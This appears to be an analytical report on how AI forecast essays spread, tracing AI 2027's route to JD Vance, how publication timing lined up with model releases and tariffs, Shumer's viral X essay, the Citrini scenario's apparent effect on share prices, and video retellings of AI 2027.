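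At those odds, Kulveit should expect to make money only if he thinks the chance that the new scenario will match the old one is less than one in nine. The team member who wrote the announcement joked that the project was "basically giving money away to Jan". The sums are trivial, so the bets mattered mainly because they turned a vague disagreement into a public event with a date and gave critics a reason to link to the scenario. The team soon found that most of the offers were about whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028, and asked for bets on something else.

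The authors also answered readers' questions in an "ask me anything" (AMA) session on Substack. One commenter on Alexander's blog thought it was bonkers that people who expected AI to threaten humanity were responding with "Substack AMAs, NY Times interviews" and thoughtful conversation. That is a fair description of the strategy, but the team's stated aim was to get people talking about specifics, and interviews were a sensible way to do that.

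Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at the *Times*, interviewed Kokotajlo for his podcast *Interesting Times* on 15 May, six weeks after the launch (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Douthat had read the scenario quickly when it came out, and told Kokotajlo that it gave him about two hours of dark thoughts before he had to get back to writing about tariffs and the new pope. Near the start, Kokotajlo said he now expected the key events in 2028, a year later than in the scenario.

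Douthat doesn't say how he came across the scenario, though he may have seen Roose's column in his own newspaper. He interviewed the author six weeks later and was also about to interview the vice president, so reaching him was worth far more to the project than one more page view.

### How JD Vance came to mention it

Douthat interviewed Vance in Rome on 19 May and published the conversation two days later as *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Most of it is about religion, immigration and trade, but near the end Douthat turns to AI. He mentions that the last guest on his podcast had been prophesying imminent doom, and asks how much Vance worries about the technology.

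After talking about jobs, teenagers who might prefer chatbots to each other, and the possibility that no bank account would be safe from hackers, Vance brought up Douthat's previous guest without being asked. "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", he said, according to the transcript in Mowshowitz's *AI #117*. When he added, "I didn't listen to that podcast, but", Douthat cut in to say that anyone who had read the paper had got the gist.

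Vance named neither Kokotajlo nor *AI 2027*, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*. He said he had read the document but not heard Kokotajlo's interview on Douthat's podcast, which rules out the simplest explanation, that he heard the interview and was persuaded. He did not say whether he read the whole document, or when he read it in the 46 days between its launch and his remarks. He may have got it from an aide, a friend in the technology industry or the *Times*, but nobody seems to have said publicly.

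The podcast may still have played a part. The Kokotajlo episode came out four days before the meeting in Rome, and a politician preparing for an interview might well ask what the host had discussed lately. A staff member could have given him the scenario that weekend, but he could equally have read it in early April, when people in Washington were first passing it around.

Douthat asked the question that led Vance to mention *AI 2027* in public. Without that question, people outside the vice president's office might never have known he had read it. Other officials may have read other documents about AI that never came up in an interview, so Vance's remark is poor evidence that *AI 2027* was the only one to reach a senior official.

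Reading the scenario doesn't seem to have persuaded Vance. Earlier in the same conversation, he had predicted fairly slow change and said that truck drivers would end up with better hours and higher pay. When Douthat then asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control, Vance answered, "I don't know". He worried that China would carry on and that Americans would end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

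People disagreed about whether Vance's answer was a success for the authors. One critic of the scenario argued that if they had wanted the White House to take a pause seriously, they had failed completely, because Vance had come away thinking about an arms race. Someone replied that Vance had already moved a long way by not rejecting a pause at once, since the usual attitude in Washington to any new technology is that America must beat China. Mowshowitz similarly called the answer a lot better than he would have expected. Vance had worried about China long before April 2025, so it is hard to tell from his answer how the scenario changed his thinking.

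Mowshowitz put the episode under the heading "Write That Essay" and commented, "You'd be surprised who might read it". *Situational Awareness* had also attracted a reader close to the White House. Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, praised it on social media. Mowshowitz also quoted the writer Patrick McKenzie, who argued that senior politicians and their staff will read something about AI anyway, so people with good ideas might as well supply it. Both essays had advantages that other writers may lack, since they came from former OpenAI employees whom a famous podcaster interviewed on launch day.

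Vance's remark soon became a credential. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the critic Gary Marcus mocked the authors' revised dates and described the scenario as name-checked by the vice president and "lauded by The New York Times". Neither description is quite right, since Vance never used the name and Roose had serious doubts. In 2026 Rodriguez and Cox introduced a podcast episode about *AI 2040* by saying that Kokotajlo's previous scenario had been "read by millions, including US Vice President Vance". By then the remark, which took up a few seconds of an interview in Rome, had largely replaced the 2021 blog post and the dispute with OpenAI that were used to explain who Kokotajlo was in 2025.

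## Timing around model releases and other news

The AI Futures Project could plan interviews for the launch of *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025 months ahead, but it couldn't control the other news that week. On 2 April President Trump announced tariffs on imports from almost every country, and share prices crashed. *AI 2027* still reached a large audience, which counts against the idea that these documents succeeded because of their timing.

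Good timing can mean that an author wrote in response to the news, held a finished text until the right moment, or was helped by an event they knew nothing about. People can also look back at a success and assume that something that happened around the same time caused it. That mistake is easy to make with AI, because companies release new models so often that almost every document comes out near a release. Publication near a public holiday can also look planned. *AI 2040* appeared in the week after America's 250th birthday, after the team had delayed it and then pushed it forward. Scott Alexander told readers of Astral Codex Ten that the timing was a "total coincidence."

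One way to check is to ask whether the author would have written a different document if the event had never happened.

### How a release can help

After a model release, readers can test claims about AI for themselves. The hosts of TBPN, a technology talk show, had done something similar just before they discussed Shumer's "Something Big Is Happening" in February 2026. They had used AI coding agents to build Claude With Ads, which Fortune (2026) described as a parody website, between a Friday and a Sunday. According to TBPN Digest (2026), the job would have taken a week by hand or cost $10,000 to outsource, and the team probably wouldn't have bothered. This gave the hosts their own experience to compare with Shumer's claims on air. They thought the speed-up was real but the essay's comparison with Covid was premature.

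Journalists also have to explain what a new model means, and an essay that has just appeared saves them some work. People who are already worried or excited about a release may be more likely to share a text that puts their feelings into words. In the simple model of sharing, press coverage enlarges the seed audience, S, while a receptive mood raises R, the number of new readers each reader brings in. These effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them for the scenario documents.

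### *Situational Awareness* and the turmoil at OpenAI

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | OpenAI fires Leopold Aschenbrenner |
| 13 May | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| 14–17 May | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team, leave OpenAI, and the team dissolves |
| 28 May | OpenAI says it has begun training its next leading model |
| 4 June | Aschenbrenner publishes *Situational Awareness*. On the same day, current and former AI company employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, publish an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks |
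| 10 June | Apple announces that it will build ChatGPT into the iPhone |

A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune that Aschenbrenner knew how to capture the attention of powerful people: "Even if the details were wrong, the timing was perfect." This is the best-known statement that timing mattered for any of the documents, but it was about the "mood of the moment", not a model release. People wanted the United States to beat China and to take AI security more seriously. That mood lasted for years, so it can't explain why June 2024 was better than March or October. The researcher was also speaking more than a year later, when the essays were already famous, and their success may have made the timing look better in hindsight.

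GPT-4o came out three weeks before the essays but probably had little to do with them. Aschenbrenner argued from the trend between GPT-2 and GPT-4, so he could have published the same chart if GPT-4o had arrived a month later. The turmoil at OpenAI probably mattered more. It made the company's attitude to safety a news story just before Aschenbrenner, a former member of the disbanded team, published his account of what insiders believed. His dismissal, which was not his choice, also left him free to publish. He did choose the date, since he had a podcast interview and investors ready for it. The open letter published the same day was probably a coincidence, and it may have helped him or competed with him for attention.

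### *AI 2027* and the tariffs

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI adds a new image generator to ChatGPT |
| 2 April | Trump announces the tariffs |
| 3 April | The AI Futures Project publishes *AI 2027* |
| 3–4 April | US share prices crash |
| 5 April | Meta releases Llama 4, and a dispute about its test scores follows |
| 9 April | Trump pauses many of the tariffs for 90 days |
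| 16 April | OpenAI releases o3 and o4-mini |

Even media about AI covered the tariffs first. On 4 April the newsletter ExoBrain (2025) led with the tariffs and the Dow's worst drop since 2020, followed by a new OpenAI test and then *AI 2027*. A week later Roose and Newton opened their *Hard Fork* episode with what the tariffs meant for four companies, then turned to Kokotajlo. *AI CEO*, a video from the YouTube channel AI Explained, opened with the stock crash and reached the scenario after 13 minutes.

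According to an article on the Taiwanese site SayIt, tariffs dominated the headlines when *AI 2027* came out, but the scenario was an "even hotter topic" inside Silicon Valley's technology giants and leading AI labs. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it is plausible that people who work on AI would talk about a forecast of their own industry even in a week of major trade news.

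The technology analyst Azeem Azhar estimated that the tariffs could raise the cost of a cutting-edge AI data centre by 15–17% or more, and wondered whether this would disrupt the scenario's forecast. The AI Futures Project replied that the computing power used for the largest AI systems grows about fourfold each year, so the delay would be a few months at most. If a 17% higher cost meant proportionally less computing power, growth at that rate would make up the loss in about six weeks. The team admitted that a recession might matter more.

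No model release prompted *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had promised a sequel to his 2021 forecast, but OpenAI limited what he could say in public while he worked there. According to Astral Codex Ten, he left and then founded the project to produce that sequel. The team would have published much the same story if Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in May. Still, leading companies released several models around that time, and it would be easy to credit one of them. The most useful release came after the launch, when METR's results for o3 and o4-mini appeared on the team's flawed chart.

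*AI 2027* shows that a scenario document can do well without being tied to a model release, even in a terrible week for getting attention. Timing may still matter, since it might have had twice as many visitors in a quieter week. It also had much of its seed audience arranged beforehand, so it depended less on the day's news than an essay posted without press coverage would.

### Two essays in February 2026

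Shumer's essay and the Citrini essay came out only 12 days apart, so one calendar covers both.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 January | Anthropic releases 11 plugins for Claude Cowork, its AI agent for office work |
| 3 February | US software shares sink further |
| 5 February | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 8 February | The Super Bowl includes rival advertisements by AI companies |
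| 10 February | Shumer posts "Something Big Is Happening" on X |
| 20 February | The Supreme Court strikes down Trump's tariffs, and he announces a new 10% rate |
| 21 February | Trump raises the new rate to 15% |
| 22 February | Citrini Research and Alap Shah publish "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" |
| 23 February | The Dow falls by more than 800 points |
| By 26 February | Citadel Securities publishes its rebuttal |

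Shumer's essay depends on the news of two model releases. In a passage quoted in Fortune's *The flawed assumptions behind Matt Shumer's viral X post*, he names both models released on 5 February and writes that "something clicked". He compares the feeling to noticing that the water around you has risen to your chest.

In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026), Shumer said he wrote his essay over Super Bowl weekend to explain AI to his parents. He is the only source for this, but the dates fit. The game was on Sunday 8 February, three days after the releases and two days before the post. VibeCodeHQ, a less reliable source, says he put the essay on his own blog on 9 February, which would also fit. He told TBPN he had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex, so he could have started thinking about the essay sooner, but he can't have finished the passage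 about both releases much before they happened.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) called the model the company's first that was "instrumental in creating itself", which gave Shumer a company source for the claim that AI was helping to build AI. Investors had also started to worry about AI's effect on office work. Semafor's *Software stock slide worsens on AI fears* (2026) linked the fall in software stocks on 3 February to Anthropic's new tools for legal, sales and marketing tasks. The Australian Computer Society reported that software shares had lost about $1 trillion since 28 January. On the Monday after the Super Bowl, Oreskovic (2026) warned in *Fortune* that Opus 4.6 could make the sell-off worse. Shumer published the next day, when many reporters needed someone to explain why this mattered to ordinary people.

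### Warnings that got less attention

If releases and a nervous mood were enough, other warnings from the same weeks should have spread too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares several people who resigned from AI companies and posted about the danger:

| Author | Date of post | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
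| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million within days |

Publishing a warning near a major model release does not guarantee it a large audience. Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril" reached far fewer people than Shumer's essay, which came out the same month and drew tens of millions of views within two days. Both appeared when the same models were new and the public was anxious, and Sharma had worked on safety at one of the companies concerned. Leike's post, published four days after the release of GPT-4o, reached more people than Sharma's but far fewer than Coxon's. The comparison is imperfect because these were short resignation posts rather than long essays.

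Lichtenberg thinks timing explains Coxon's success. He points out that American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and that 64% of people in a later poll said building them rapidly was not a good thing. Coxon therefore had an angrier public to appeal to than Leike did. This reasonably explains the gap between Leike in 2024 and Coxon in late 2026, but not the gap between Sharma and Shumer, who posted in the same month. Lichtenberg also discusses "availability cascades", a term from the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein for beliefs that seem more plausible because people keep hearing them. A cascade can start because a few large accounts happen to share one post and not another, and the post they shared would later seem perfectly timed.

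Long essays may well follow the same pattern. Many of the forgotten ones must have come out within days of a model release, but nobody seems to have counted them. We can't tell from the successful essays alone whether a release improves an essay's chances. A proper test would take every long essay about AI from one year, record how soon after a major release each appeared, and compare their audiences.

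### The Citrini essay and a falling market

The Citrini essay was a response to a stock sell-off. James van Geelen, who founded Citrini Research, said in the Odd Lots podcast episode *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026) that the essay was meant to connect a fall in software and financial technology shares with a rise in bonds. One index of software shares lost a quarter of its value between 12 January and 23 February. The sell-off was familiar enough by 17 February that Bove (2026) reported on an investor who saw it as a chance to buy, in *Investor Dan Ives says the tech selloff that has been spooking markets*.

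Van Geelen chose his subject to fit the news, but he says the reaction surprised him. He told Bloomberg, as quoted in Fahrutdinov's *"Alchemist" who earned 200%*, that he would have charged for the essay if he had expected it to move share prices. He thought investors were already tense about geopolitics, tariffs and software, and that the essay brought their anxiety to its peak.

He published on a Sunday, and Monday was the first day of trading since Trump had announced the 15% tariff. Reporters disagreed about which of the two had caused the fall:

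- Zahn (2026), in *Dow closes down more than 800 points after Trump ratchets up tariffs*, put the tariffs in the headline.
- Edwards (2026), in *With his tariff plan in tatters*, gave two sources of the panic, "one real and one fictitious", and blamed the essay for much of the 3.82% fall in software shares.
- Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said the dip might be the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".
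- The *Financial Times*, quoted by Edwards, thought that an expensive market was "looking for an excuse to fall".

IBM fell 13%, its worst day since 2000. Edwards mentioned the fall in his account of the essay's effects, but *Stock Market Update* attributed it to news that Claude could modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many large organisations still use. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), a study designed to isolate the effect of individual AI announcements on share prices, left 23 February out of its table because the date overlapped too closely with the 24th.

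The essay probably moved some shares, though not the whole market. The best evidence is that two companies it named, the delivery service DoorDash and the payments company American Express, both fell after publication, according to Fahrutdinov. Neither would obviously be hurt by a tariff on imports or by an AI that can rewrite old code.

The Citrini essay's reach hardly depended on how much of the market's fall it caused. A large fall is front-page news, and every reporter who mentioned the essay as a possible cause told more people about it. The tariffs made the fall larger, so they probably helped the essay spread, whereas in April 2025 tariff news had competed with *AI 2027* for attention.

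### Search and traffic data

Public search and traffic figures are too crude to show whether attention rose with a document or with the news around it. Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply on 5 June 2025, two months after *AI 2027* came out, and fell back just as sharply on 2 August. Neither date matches anything in the scenario's calendar, and such sudden changes may have more to do with how Google counts searches than with public interest.

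Similarweb (2025) estimated that the average visit to the *AI 2027* site in October 2025 lasted two minutes and 45 seconds, and ranked the site about 65,000th in the world. The site therefore still had an audience six months after its launch, although an average visitor would have had time to read only about 660 words. Monthly estimates can't show what happened on a particular day, but the project's own daily counts could show whether visits fell during the market crash of 3–4 April, and whether they jumped on 16 April, when o3 was released, or on 21 May, when the *New York Times* published the interview in which Vance mentioned the scenario.

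## Essays posted directly on X and Substack

Matt Shumer and Citrini Research posted their essays on X and Substack, where most posts look alike, rather than building microsites. But both essays made national news within days, so they are the obvious cases to weigh against the theory that *AI 2027* owed its success to its design.

### A warning for people outside the industry

Shumer starts with a memory that almost every adult shares, the weeks just before the Covid shutdowns. The blog post *Matt: Something Big* quotes his opening, in which the stock market is doing well, children are at school, and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seems to have spent too long in a strange corner of the internet. About three weeks later, offices are closed. Shumer thinks AI is now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid.

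Readers can follow the comparison with February 2020 without knowing anything about AI. It also discourages doubt, because anyone who finds the essay exaggerated seems to be repeating the mistake people made then. This is persuasive but unfair, since most alarming rumours aren't followed by a pandemic.

Shumer addresses the essay to the people in his life who don't work in AI. In the shortened version that Fortune published, *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) says he has been giving them the "polite, cocktail-party version" because the honest one sounds as if he has lost his mind. He writes, "I am no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job", and describes telling an AI what app he wants, leaving his computer for four hours, and coming back to find the app built and tested.

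He also answers an objection many readers would have had, that they tried ChatGPT in 2023 and found it unimpressive. He says they were right, but that the free versions are more than a year behind what paying customers get.

The longest part of the Fortune version is advice. Shumer tells readers to pay $20 a month for Claude or ChatGPT, pick the strongest model in the menu, and spend an hour a day trying to make it do something new. He also suggests building up savings and being careful with new debt. Berger and Milkman found that practical usefulness made newspaper articles more likely to be shared, and this essay is far more practically useful than a forecast about superintelligence.

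Shumer ends the essay by asking readers to "share it with someone in your life who should be thinking about this", adding that they could give someone they care about a head start. He is directly trying to get each reader to bring in others, and the appeal lets people think of forwarding the essay as a kindness.

Shumer said he wrote his essay for his parents because he couldn't find anything suitable to give them. In the interview that QOSHE reposted, he called the existing essays "written for nerds by nerds" and said their authors almost took pride in sounding clever. He told TBPN Digest's hosts that essays by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, were rigorous but hard to read for people who don't know the technology. The technology writer M.G. Siegler likewise wrote in *Love It If We Made It* that Shumer's essay was good mainly because it was "digestible", unlike Amodei's latest.

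### Two days of growth

The newsletter article *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* reported that the post had over 20 million views on X within 24 hours and 65 million after about two days. Om Malik found 75 million on 12 February, and Advisor Perspectives' *AI panic ignores important evidence* (2026) put the total at more than 80 million by 18 February, eight days after the essay was posted. Roughly nine-tenths of the known views therefore came in the first two or three days.

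These view counts are impressions, and few people who saw the post responded to it. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* reported 53,000 likes when the count stood at 33 million, or about one like for every 620 views.

Fortune published its version at 9:22 on the morning after the post, which made the essay available to people who never use X. Briefly's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him* reported that the view count on X had passed 60 million by that evening, so the fastest growth came on the day the press began covering the essay. Press coverage may have sent people to X, or X's software may have been showing the post to more people anyway.

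Arguments about the essay also helped it spread, since a post attacking an essay can bring it new readers just as well as one praising it. Mediaite found that even the staff of the *Daily Wire*, a conservative news site, disagreed about it. Matt Walsh, one of its hosts, called it "a really good article", while its Washington bureau chief, Tim Rice, mocked it as a man who sells AI tools telling everyone to buy AI tools. The disagreement gave Fortune several stories, including a hostile commentary that it ran nine days after publishing the essay itself.

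### What X offered long articles

Shumer used Articles, X's format for texts much longer than an ordinary post. According to X's documentation, an Article can contain formatted text, images, links and other people's posts. Readers don't have to leave X to read one.

X had only recently opened its Articles format to all Premium subscribers, on 7 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X doubles creator revenue pool and offers $1M for top article*. Before that, only subscribers to the more expensive Premium+ plan could publish Articles, according to Social Media Today.

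X was also spending money to attract long articles. In *Creator Updates + $1M Article Contest* (2026), X announced that it had more than doubled the pool of money it shares with people who post. It now based payments on how often Premium users saw a post in their main feed, and said it might give Articles more weight than short posts. Shumer could have earned money from the essay if he had joined the programme, but there is no public record of a payment.

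The company also offered $1 million for the top Article of one payment period. Entries had to be original, at least 1,000 words and by someone in the United States, and X judged them mainly by views from Premium users. Coinlive's *The Race For The Million Dollar Article* gives the entry dates as 16 to 28 January, so Shumer posted too late to enter. The prize went to an article alleging corruption in government contracts with the consulting firm Deloitte, according to Briefly's *X Awards $1 Million to Top Article for January*.

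February 2026 was probably a good month to publish 5,000 words on X, because the company had just taught its users to expect long articles and had a commercial reason to want them to do well. But X's announcement was about pay and included no promise to show Articles to more people. Every other Premium subscriber could use the same format and had the same incentives, so these can't explain why Shumer's essay did so much better than theirs.

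### The case against Shumer

Most critics accepted that AI had improved quickly but objected to Shumer's conclusions. *Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, whose author teaches executives to use AI, calls the essay's facts "largely solid" but rejects the inference that what happened in software will happen in every other office job. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but lawyers have no automatic test for a contract. The author also wrote that he was far from able to leave an AI alone for four hours in his own work, and that Claude Code had made three basic mistakes for him that day.

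Another complaint was missing context. Kumar checked the essay claim by claim in *Something Big Is Being Sold* and found that "almost nothing in the post is a lie", but thought Shumer had removed the caveats. For example, Shumer cites METR's measurements of how long a task AI can do alone and projects them forward to tasks lasting months, but omits that these figures are for tasks at which the AI succeeds only half the time. Chilson and Frazier (2026) called the essay's tone and other conclusions irresponsible in *Something big is happening in AI*, a commentary whose title echoes Shumer's.

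Shumer also had money at stake. He runs OthersideAI, which sells the writing assistant HyperWrite, and he told TBPN that he had invested in the chip company Etched and in several start-ups that make tools for AI agents. Rice's joke is slightly inaccurate, since in the Fortune version Shumer tells people to buy Claude or ChatGPT and never recommends HyperWrite. He also says near the start that he builds and invests in AI, but he doesn't list his investments there, and several of them would gain if more people used AI agents.

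Other critics brought up a dispute from 2024, when Shumer announced an AI model called Reflection as the best open-source model in the world. In a hostile account, LowEndBox, a site about cheap web hosting, says that people who downloaded the model found it did about as well as Meta's Llama 3 and worse than Llama 3.1. The version that Shumer offered online identified itself as Claude, and LowEndBox accuses him of passing users' questions to Anthropic's model. Shumer apologised that September for getting ahead of himself. The episode matters more for the parts of his essay that rest on his word alone, including the apps that are "usually perfect" when he returns, than for claims that others can check, such as the release of new models.

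Some readers dismissed the essay because Shumer had used AI to write it. Jeffrey Bilbro, an editor at *Front Porch Republic*, called it "AI-generated word salad". Shumer said he had given Claude a pile of articles, told it where he disagreed, and spent over an hour answering its questions. He then wrote a draft himself and used Claude to criticise it. He told his interviewer that if an essay AI had helped with got millions of views, "it's clearly good enough". The *Washington Post* columnist Megan McArdle made a similar argument. But views measure only how much attention the essay attracted, which its critics never disputed.

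Shumer's main reply was that people deserve a warning even if he has only a 20% chance of being right. He also told TBPN that AI would not transform every field overnight, and that it would be years before AI argued cases in court. These positions are reasonable, but the essay is much more confident. In it, he tells readers that "we're not making predictions" and that the future is already here. A version that put the odds at 20% would have been easier to defend but probably less popular.

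### A memo with real companies in it

The Citrini essay began when Alap Shah, of the firm LOTUS, asked what would happen if optimism about AI turned out to be right and that was bad for the economy. He and Citrini worked out an answer together, and Citrini Research wrote it up. Shah also wrote two companion pieces, which got much less attention.

Its heading gives both the real date and 30 June 2028. The text imitates the notes that investors read every day, including invented news headlines in capital letters. In one, from October 2026, the software company ServiceNow cuts 15% of its staff and its shares fall 18%. The authors explain that ServiceNow charges its customers for each employee who uses its software, so customers that replace employees with AI also cancel licences.

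Unlike *AI 2027*, the essay names real companies, and it gives the ticker symbols of several that Citrini expected to suffer. The delivery service DoorDash is the "poster child" for businesses that depend on habit, because an AI agent ordering dinner will compare twenty apps instead of opening a favourite. American Express suffers because its well-paid customers lose their jobs and because shopping agents avoid the 2–3% fee on card payments. Any investor who owned these shares had a reason to keep reading and to send the essay to colleagues.

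Naming real companies, rather than fictional ones such as OpenBrain, also drew replies that reporters could quote. Andy Fang, a co-founder of DoorDash, answered on X that "the ground is shifting underneath our feet" and that the industry would have to adapt. Vlastelica and Ford quoted him in their Bloomberg story, *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade*.

Reporters disagreed about how well known Citrini was. Vlastelica and Ford called it a "little known firm", while Quartz's *Doomsday Substack post rattles markets* called it one of the best-known and most widely read financial newsletters on Substack. Both could be right if the newsletter was famous mainly among investors. Neither report gave subscriber numbers, so the size of the initial audience is unclear. That audience probably suited the subject, though, because people who pay for market research often work with others who do.

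James van Geelen, Citrini's founder, had worked as a paramedic and helped found a medical marijuana dispensary before he wrote about markets. He had no inside knowledge of AI companies, but for this audience, a record of useful investment research may have mattered more than a job at OpenAI.

The post that launched Citrini Research's 7,000-word essay got 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026). Newsletters gave figures of 16 million and 22 million. The essay was free to read, but commenting under it would have cost $190 a month, which was partly why one reader started a LessWrong thread about it. Charging for comments may have pushed the discussion onto sites where new people could find it.

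### Which shares fell

The essay came out on a Sunday. On Monday 23 February the S&P 500 fell 1.0% and the Dow 1.7%, and many of the companies in the essay fell much further. The table combines closing prices from *Stock Market Update* with figures from Quartz and from Vlastelica and Ford.

| Company | Fall on 23 February | Its part in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.1% | None |
| CrowdStrike | Almost 10% | None |
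| KKR | 8.9% | Owns an insurer, and its shares fall as software loans go bad |
| Capital One | 8.8% | Its shares fall more than 10% over several weeks in 2027 |
| American Express | 7.2% | Suffers most among the card companies |
| DoorDash | About 7% | Loses its customers' loyalty to AI agents |
| Monday.com | About 7% | Customers threaten to build their own software |
| Blackstone | At least 6% | Leads the lenders in a record default |
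| Visa, Mastercard, Uber and Apollo | At least 4% each | Lose fees, customers or money on loans |

A former Morgan Stanley analyst told Quartz that "every stock that got mentioned got mauled". The *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in GoLocalProv's *U.S.: Dow Plummets, It May Have Been Caused By One AI Warning*, noted that the essay named many of the falling companies. *Barron's* reported that people were already calling the drop the "Citrini selloff".

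Other news could explain much of this. The two largest falls in the table were at IBM and CrowdStrike, which are not part of the story. IBM fell after Anthropic published a post about modernising old COBOL programs. CrowdStrike fell after Anthropic released a tool that looks for security flaws, according to Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*. That Associated Press report led with the tariffs and never mentioned Citrini. Investors in lending firms were already nervous because Blue Owl, one of KKR's competitors, had restricted withdrawals the week before. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* added that shares were unusually expensive compared with profits.

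The timing of the wider market fall suggests that something more than weekend reading of the essay drove it, perhaps Anthropic's COBOL post or the growing press coverage of the essay. City AM says the essay had circulated on trading desks over the weekend, so the people who read it there could have sold as soon as the market opened. But the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and briefly rose, as Sosnick (2026) noted with surprise in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*. This evidence isn't decisive, because an index can hide early falls in a few companies.

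The market had already had a larger fall before the Citrini essay appeared. On 12 February, the S&P 500 lost 1.6% as investors sold shares in companies that AI might hurt, according to *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026). Shumer had posted his essay two days earlier, so anyone who attributes the later fall to the Citrini essay because of the dates could just as easily attribute this one to Shumer's.

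The best evidence that the essay affected share prices comes from the card companies American Express and Capital One. *Stock Market Update* doesn't mention Citrini, but it attributes their falls to fears that AI would reduce spending by high earners, which is also the essay's central argument. But Citrini had picked companies that looked vulnerable to AI, and these would tend to fall more than average on any day when investors worried about AI. A convincing test would compare them with equally vulnerable companies that the essay left out. The press reports did not include this comparison, so they showed that a link was plausible but not that the essay caused the falls.

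A plausible link between the scenario and the market's fall was enough to produce headlines, because a fall caused by a piece of fiction makes a better story than one with five causes. Michael O'Rourke, chief strategist at the brokerage JonesTrading, told Bloomberg that the market had shrugged off real bad news, and "now a literal work of fiction sends it into a tailspin".

Economists were less impressed. Axios questioned whether companies could replace workers that quickly and whether Washington would do so little about mass unemployment. Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at Stripe, thought AI would probably not differ fundamentally from earlier shocks. Citadel Securities published a rebuttal which, in Lichtenberg's summary, accused the essay of ignoring basic macroeconomics.

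The authors had answered part of this criticism in advance. They called the essay a scenario rather than a prediction, and at the end they wrote that they were "certain some of these scenarios won't materialize" and reminded readers that it was still February 2026. This is a fair defence against the charge of false certainty, but it doesn't address the economists' objection that the chain of events was implausible even as a scenario.

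### Is a special website necessary?

These two essays became famous without an interactive website, but *AI 2027* had more reason to have one. X shows posts to people who weren't looking for them, and Substack emails new essays to subscribers. A new website has no such audience, so it depends on other people linking to it, and a striking design gives them a reason to. The February essays were also short enough to read in one sitting, whereas someone halfway through the 71 pages of *AI 2027* may need a dashboard to keep track of the story.

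Both essays also use plain text to do part of what a dashboard does, which is to show how fast things are moving. Citrini's invented headlines include a date, a number and a direction, much as the changing statistics beside *AI 2027* do. Shumer conveys speed by reminding people how quickly their lives changed in March 2020. If readers mainly need a quick and concrete sense of that speed, animation is an expensive way to provide it and not the only one.

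The comparison also leaves out the number of attempts. Shumer wrote his essay within days and thanked three people for comments on drafts, while *AI 2027* took a team many months. Posting on X or Substack is so easy that a great many people do it, and nearly all of their essays about AI go unnoticed. Two successes out of thousands of attempts would be a much lower success rate than one out of a handful of microsites. Nobody has counted the attempts, so a good website could still greatly improve a document's chances.

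## Videos, translations and other retellings

Many people know the plot of *AI 2027* from a video, a news story or a summary on social media and have never opened its website. Retellings can reach people the original would never have reached, but the people who make them choose what to leave out.

### An estimate of 100 million people

In Lightcone Infrastructure's fundraising appeal, Oliver Habryka guesses that around 100 million people have read or watched articles, videos and posts about the scenario. He mentions that the two most popular YouTube videos had about 9 million and 4 million views, and that hundreds of news stories had appeared in more than a dozen languages. He doesn't explain how he arrived at 100 million.

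The two videos account for only 13 million of the 100 million. If the other 87 million came entirely from, say, 500 news stories, each story would have needed about 174,000 readers, which is a lot for an average article. Social media could easily account for the rest if impressions count, since Shumer's essay alone got over 75 million. So 100 million views of some kind is plausible, but 100 million different people is much less so, because anyone interested in AI probably saw several retellings.

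A comment below the appeal says the *AI 2027* site had about 5 million unique users and 10 million page views in 2025. Even if Habryka's estimate is five times too high, retellings would still have reached about four times as many people as the site did. The 5 million is also uncertain, because Lightcone says AI agents browsing the web have made Google Analytics less reliable. It thinks they may have doubled the apparent growth of its own forum.

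If the 5 million figure and the early count of almost a million visitors are both roughly right, most of the site's users arrived after the launch coverage had faded, and some probably came because of a video.

### The 80,000 Hours video

The bigger of the two videos is Aric Floyd's *We're not ready for superintelligence*, which 80,000 Hours released on 9 July 2025, three months after the scenario. It lasts about 35 minutes and was the first long video on a new YouTube channel, AI in Context. Its makers expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. It had 178,000 by the third day and 8.9 million by December, and has since passed 10 million.

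At the end of 2025, 80,000 Hours published a retrospective comparing this video with the channel's second long video, about "MechaHitler", the name Elon Musk's chatbot Grok used for itself in July 2025.

| Measure | *AI 2027* video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Production time | About 9 weeks | About 11 weeks |
| Direct costs | About $50,000 | About $64,000 |
| Total cost, with staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
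| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |
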